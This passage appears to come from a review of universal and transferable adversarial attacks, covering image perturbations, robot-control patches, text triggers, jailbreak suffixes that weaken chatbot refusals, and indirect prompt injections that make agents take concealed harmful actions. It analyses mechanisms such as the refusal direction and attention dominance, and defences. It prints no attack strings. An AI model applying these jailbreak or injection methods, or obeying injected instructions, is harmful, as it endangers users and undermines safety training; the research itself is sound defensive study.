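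The researchers tested the perturbations on nine encoders outside the pools. In zero-shot classification, the encoder matches a picture with the names of the classes, without training on that dataset. In retrieval, it finds the right caption for a picture, or the right picture for a caption. The success rate is the share of the clean score that the attack removes, so it excludes errors the encoder makes without the attack. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%.

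| Encoders in the pool | Used per step | Classification, average of eight datasets | Finding the caption | Finding the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4 | 42.3 | 34.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6 | 71.8 | 65.8 |

The best earlier universal attack averaged 51.6% on classification. Most of the improvement comes with the first 16 encoders, and doubling the pool from 32 to 64 adds only 2 points. Having a varied pool accounts for nearly all of the 20.8-point gain over a single encoder. In the ablation by Huang and colleagues, choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave 66.9%, only 2.3 points less than using their rule, which favours encoders that are harder to fool. This doesn't support their claim that the rule is the main reason for the attack's success.

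The same perturbations affected models trained for other tasks, though unevenly. With the pool of 64, BLIP-2 lost 64.1% of its captioning quality on the MSCOCO photographs, OpenFlamingo 53.3%, LLaVA 29.6% and MiniGPT-4 28.6%. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, BLIP-2 lost 67.3% of its accuracy, but MiniGPT-4 lost only 4.0%, less than it had lost under an older attack. All four models date from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

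X-Transfer shows that a single perturbation can work across images, datasets, encoders and tasks, but it doesn't test whether image-specific perturbations computed on the same 64 encoders would transfer even better. Its results do complicate one reading of the negative result, that a recognisable pattern is in itself a sign of poor transfer. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, perturbations looked more like recognisable objects as they had to work on more images, and they contained fewer of the patterns that networks share. In X-Transfer, perturbations also became visually clearer as the pool of encoders grew, but they succeeded more often.

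### Patches against robot control models

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, attacked models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their universal perturbation is a visible square patch that covers about 5% of the image. They optimised it on the model OpenVLA-7B and tested it on other models in a simulator, with 400 attempts per model. The table gives the percentage of tasks the robot completed. OpenVLA-oft-w is one model trained on all four groups of tasks, and OpenVLA-oft refers to four models, each trained on one group.

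| Patch | OpenVLA-oft-w | OpenVLA-oft | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.25 | 97.00 | 92.00 |
| Optimised on simulated scenes | 5.75 | 43.50 | 86.00 |
| Best earlier patch, simulated scenes | 41.25 | 60.75 | 88.50 |
| Optimised on real-world recordings | 40.25 | 61.50 | 83.50 |
| Best earlier patch, real-world recordings | 65.00 | 84.50 | 89.00 |

The patch nearly disables OpenVLA-oft-w, but both OpenVLA-oft models are further-trained versions of the surrogate. On π0, which has a different architecture and different training data, the success rate falls by only 6.0 to 8.5 percentage points. A patch of random noise lowered the success rate of the original OpenVLA models by about 5 points, from 76.5% to 71.7%. Without the same control on π0, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the pattern rather than from having any patch in view. Lu and colleagues also tried the patch on a physical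 robot, which failed every attempt, but they ran only three tasks, three times each.

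## The two properties in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a single level, but can change text only by swapping one token for another, so text attacks can't take small steps along the gradient, as image attacks do. *GhostPrompt* gives this discreteness as one reason earlier work on universal image perturbations does not carry over directly.

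Text also has no budget that keeps a change invisible. An attacker can limit how many tokens they add, but a reader will notice even one. In place of the vector $v$, the attacker usually has a fixed string $s$ and adds it before or after the input $q$. Writing $q\oplus s$ for the combined text, the string's success rate on a model $f$ is

$$U_f(s)=\mathbb{P}_q\big(f(q\oplus s)\ \text{meets the attacker's goal}\big).$$

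The string is universal for $f$ if this rate is high over many inputs, such as different requests to a chatbot. It transfers if the same string also works on another model $g$.

Because the change is visible, researchers need another reason to call the output wrong. One way is to add text that leaves the correct answer unchanged. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added short, irrelevant remarks to mathematics problems. They found the remarks using DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, then transferred them to more advanced reasoning models. One remark about cats doubled the chance of a wrong answer to simple problems, according to heise online's *Cats irritate reasoning models*. For harmful requests, the correct output is a refusal and the attacker wants compliance, so the success rate depends on who or what judges the answers.

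### Triggers for classifiers and question answering

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng et al., 2019) adapted universal perturbations to text. One target was a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Adding the same three words to the start of every positive sentence cut accuracy on those sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another three words cut accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6% to 23.6%. The researchers excluded words that express sentiment, since adding "amazing" to a bad review could change what it means. The effect grew with the number of added words: accuracy on positive sentences fell to 46% with one word and to 13% with ten.

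They also attacked models trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The researchers chose trigger words using two models, ESIM and DA, and kept a third, DA-ELMo, to test transfer. The table gives accuracy in per cent when they added one word to the second sentence.

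| True relation | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | "championship" | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | "nobody" | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | "joyously" | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

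"Nobody" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so some of these changed answers are not clearly mistakes. But "championship" does not contradict anything and works about as well on entailment pairs, so a reversal of meaning can't explain the effect. The triggers transferred almost perfectly to the held-out model on entailment pairs.

The cause lies largely in the data. Some words occur much more often in SNLI's contradictions than in its other sentences, and "nobody" has the strongest association with them. When Wallace and colleagues picked words by this association, without attacking any model, DA's accuracy on entailment pairs fell to between 1.45% and 3.77%. Such a word is universal because a model that has learned the shortcut applies it whatever the rest of the sentence contains, and it is transferable because other models trained on SNLI learn the same shortcut. This is a textual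 counterpart of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described in images.

Transfer was weaker in question answering. The models tested answer a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues added to every paragraph a short string containing a false answer, and counted a success only when the model returned exactly that answer. They made the strings using a model called BiDAF and tested them on three others. The table gives success rates in per cent.

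| Question type | BiDAF (source) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| When | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Where | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

On average, the strings succeeded 43% of the time on the source model and 18% on the other models, though the "why" string worked better on the ELMo version than on the source. The paper's abstract gives 72% for "why" questions. That figure apparently comes from the ELMo version after the researchers shortened the string while querying that same model, so it doesn't measure transfer to a model they hadn't queried.

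Some of the effect of a trigger may come from adding any words at all. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) tested this by adding triggers found on the language model RoBERTa to inputs for classifiers built on another model, BERT. Averaged over six datasets, the better kind of three-word trigger succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 12% for three random words. The triggers did transfer, but the effect of adding any three words could account for about a third of their success rate. Results also varied widely, and on one sentiment dataset five random words did as well as the three-word trigger.

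### Strings that weaken refusals

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that a single string could weaken a chatbot's refusals of many harmful requests (universality) and could also work on models it was not made for (transferability).

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim about transfer on 13 open models. They measured how much adding a string increased a model's share of harmful answers.

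Zou and colleagues had found which combinations of source models worked best, but strings made with those combinations transferred to some models and not to others. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. These three were among six models whose developers had used preference optimisation, training that rewards preferred answers over rejected ones. Strings generally transferred poorly to these six, and did not transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama2.

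In the text of the April 2024 version of their paper, Meade and colleagues argue that the method of Zou and colleagues does not reliably find strings that work on most other models, a narrower claim than the title suggests. They do not claim that the 2023 study's results were wrong or that widely transferable strings do not exist. They reproduced some of the study's results, including transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4.

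The title also uses "universal" to mean transferable between models. Many of the strings were universal in the usual sense too. Meade and colleagues made strings using 25 harmful requests and then tried them on 25 new ones from the same collection. On four models that had learned to refuse from example answers, without preference optimisation, the strings raised the share of harmful answers even more on the new requests than on the original ones. They also worked on other kinds of requests, such as those for hate speech. Two of these models had seemed safe before the strings were added, giving harmful answers to only 2% and 5% of requests on average across five test collections.

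The negative result is least informative where the source model was itself hard to attack. Strings made for Llama2-13B raised that model's share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Strings that fail on their source model cannot test transfer, so the poor results between robust models are better evidence that working strings were hard to find than that working strings do not transfer.

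### What predicts success

Ball and colleagues measured transfer with far more strings. They made 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 strings per model, on four open models: Qwen 2.5 (3B), Vicuna (13B), Llama 2 (7B) and Llama 3.2 (1B). They tried each string on the other 99 requests. A language model judged the answers and agreed with human judges 98.65% of the time.

This intra-model transfer, the study's term for the counterpart of universality, was very uneven. Strings often worked on new requests in Qwen but seldom in Llama 3.2. Within a model, some requests were vulnerable to many strings, and some strings worked on many requests. Some strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

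The researchers tested transfer only between Qwen and Llama 3.2. Strings made on Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, worked better on Qwen than strings made on Qwen did on Llama 3.2.

To explain these differences, they used the refusal direction, which other researchers had identified earlier. It is the model's average internal representation of harmful requests minus its average representation of harmless ones:

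$$r=\bar a_{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Adding this vector to a model's representation of a harmless request makes the model refuse, and subtracting it from a harmful one makes refusal less likely. If $a$ is the representation of a request alone and $a'$ its representation with the string added, Ball and colleagues computed three quantities:

- the request's initial alignment with refusal, $a\cdot r$
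- the string's push away from refusal, $a\cdot r-a'\cdot r$
- the sideways shift, which is the length of the part of $a'-a$ perpendicular to $r$

Suppose $r=(1,0)$, the request is at $(3,1)$, and the string moves it to $(1,2)$. The initial alignment is 3, the push is 2 and the sideways shift is 1.

They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the odds of success from the three quantities together. The table gives the coefficients for transfer within each model, scaled so the quantities are comparable. A positive coefficient means success becomes more likely as the quantity grows.

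| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Initial alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The push is the most consistent predictor of success. With the other quantities at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplies the odds by 21 to 37 in three of the models, but only by about 3 in Llama 3.2. Requests that start out strongly aligned with refusal are harder to attack, especially in Vicuna. With the push controlled for, a larger sideways shift raises the odds in two models and lowers them in the other two.

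Similarity of meaning between the old and new requests explained at most 5% of the variation, so a string made for one request is only slightly more likely to work on another about a similar subject.

The push is less useful for prediction than these figures suggest. Computing it requires running the string through the model under attack, which an outsider can't do with a closed model. The push is also an intermediate step in a successful attack, in which the string moves the representation away from refusal and the model then doesn't refuse. The regression shows that attacks usually succeed this way, but it doesn't explain why a particular string has a large push.

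The evidence is weaker for transfer between models. For strings transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the push and the initial alignment predicted success much as they did within Qwen. In the opposite direction, no quantity had a significant effect, probably because so few strings succeeded. Ball and colleagues also reworded requests to test whether changing their alignment with refusal would change the success rate. The success rate changed in the expected direction, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2.

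### Strings that dominate the model's attention

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied why some strings are more universal than others by examining what the model draws on just before it answers. They made 1,200 strings on Gemma 2 (2B), each for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most strings worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. In a smaller comparison across models, single-request strings worked on an average of 11% of requests for Gemma 2, 35% for Qwen 2.5 and 2% for Llama 3.1.

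A language model uses attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the last position before the answer, each earlier token $i$ contributes a vector $y_i$, and the contributions add up to a total $y$. Ben-Tov and colleagues defined the dominance of a set of tokens $S$ as

$$D_S=\frac{\big(\sum_{i\in S} y_i\big)\cdot y}{\|y\|_2^2}.$$

The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. If the request contributes $(1,1)$ and the string contributes $(3,-1)$, the total is $(4,0)$. The string's dominance is then 12/16, or 75%, and the request's is 25%.

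Successful strings had about 1.5 times the dominance of other added texts, including handwritten instructions to comply. In some layers they accounted for nearly all of the total, while the harmful request contributed almost nothing. Across 350 strings, dominance in one of the later middle layers had a rank correlation of 0.55 with universality (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), and the most universal strings all had very high dominance.

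This relation persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts that the model had refused, so it is not merely a by-product of success. When they blocked attention from the string to the last few positions before the answer, attacks that had succeeded nearly always failed. Weakening only the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to those positions cut the success rate on a set of attacks from 60% to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen 2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about 2 percentage points or less.

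The finding suggests why one string can work with many requests. If the string supplies most of what the model uses at the point that determines its response, the request before it matters less. In Zhang and colleagues' similar account of images, a universal perturbation outweighs the picture, which acts as noise. Dominance may also produce the push that Ball and colleagues measured, because a representation that contains little of the harmful request should be less aligned with refusal. This link is plausible but untested, since neither language-model study measured both dominance and the push for the same strings.

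A correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the difference between strings unexplained, and the study doesn't show what makes a string dominant. It covers one family of attacks on small open models. It also examines one model at a time, so it leaves open whether a string that dominates one model's attention would dominate another's. Gupta and colleagues argue that attacks on inputs can transfer where attacks on representations fail, but their argument concerns models that compute the same function, so it doesn't guarantee transfer here.

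Training can reduce universality. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence of that name, reports that strings made for one request succeeded on other requests 51.3% of the time on the model Mistral-7B without the defence, and 1.8% of the time with it. The paper concludes that universality results from insufficient safety training and is not a fundamental property of such models. That inference holds only if new strings computed against the defended model also fail. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained an image network on universal perturbations, but new perturbations computed against the retrained network still fooled it.

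### Prompt injections and newer models

More recent tests concern agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email or a code editor. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a message or a web page. Here, an injection is universal if it works whatever task the user has given the agent.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found universality without transferability. Injections made to work across several tasks also worked on new tasks and in new settings, such as banking or travel. But injections made on two small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Even so, an attack that could query GPT-5 directly succeeded about 5% of the time.

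People may find attacks that automated methods miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. The organisers chose 2,679 of the 8,648 successful attacks, with at most nine per model and scenario, and replayed them on 15 models. Four models that couldn't process images or weren't tested on them received 2,449 of these attacks.

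Success rates in the replay ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL. The rate was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro. These rates are far higher than the 0.5% to 8.5% in the competition itself, because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model. Each model's rate also includes attacks that had originally worked on that same model. Opus 4.5 had 44 of these, and at least half worked again, so attacks that had originally worked on other models succeeded on it at most about 1.7% of the time.

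The source of an attack made a large difference:

- The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.
- Attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 12% to 69% of the time.
- Attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where the rate was 1% to 5%.
- Attacks from Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

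Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler possibility is that some attacks are stronger than others and some models are more robust, so an attack that succeeds against the most robust model usually succeeds against a less robust one. Image models show a similar asymmetry when their decision boundaries lie at different distances from the input. On that account, every attack that worked on Opus should work on the other models. Many did not, but attacks also failed quite often when the organisers repeated them on their source model.

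The way participants chose attacks may have exaggerated the pattern. They could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, although the interface hid the models' names. If they tried their most successful attacks on Opus 4.5, the ones that worked would transfer well partly because they had already worked on other models. With only 44 attacks, each rate for Opus 4.5 is also uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points.

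Ball and colleagues found an asymmetry in the same direction for Llama 3.2 and Qwen. The competition's result seems to conflict with that of Meade and colleagues, whose strings from robust models did not transfer. But the competition's attacks had all succeeded on their source model at least once, whereas many of Meade and colleagues' strings had barely worked on their source models. Many of the competition's attacks were also readable instructions, not meaningless strings. Models that follow instructions may share more ways of misreading instructions than of reacting to meaningless strings.

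A group of 63 attacks from one participant, all versions of one template with small changes in wording, had both properties to a considerable degree. The group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Because the wording varied, these results do not show that a single fixed string would have done as well.
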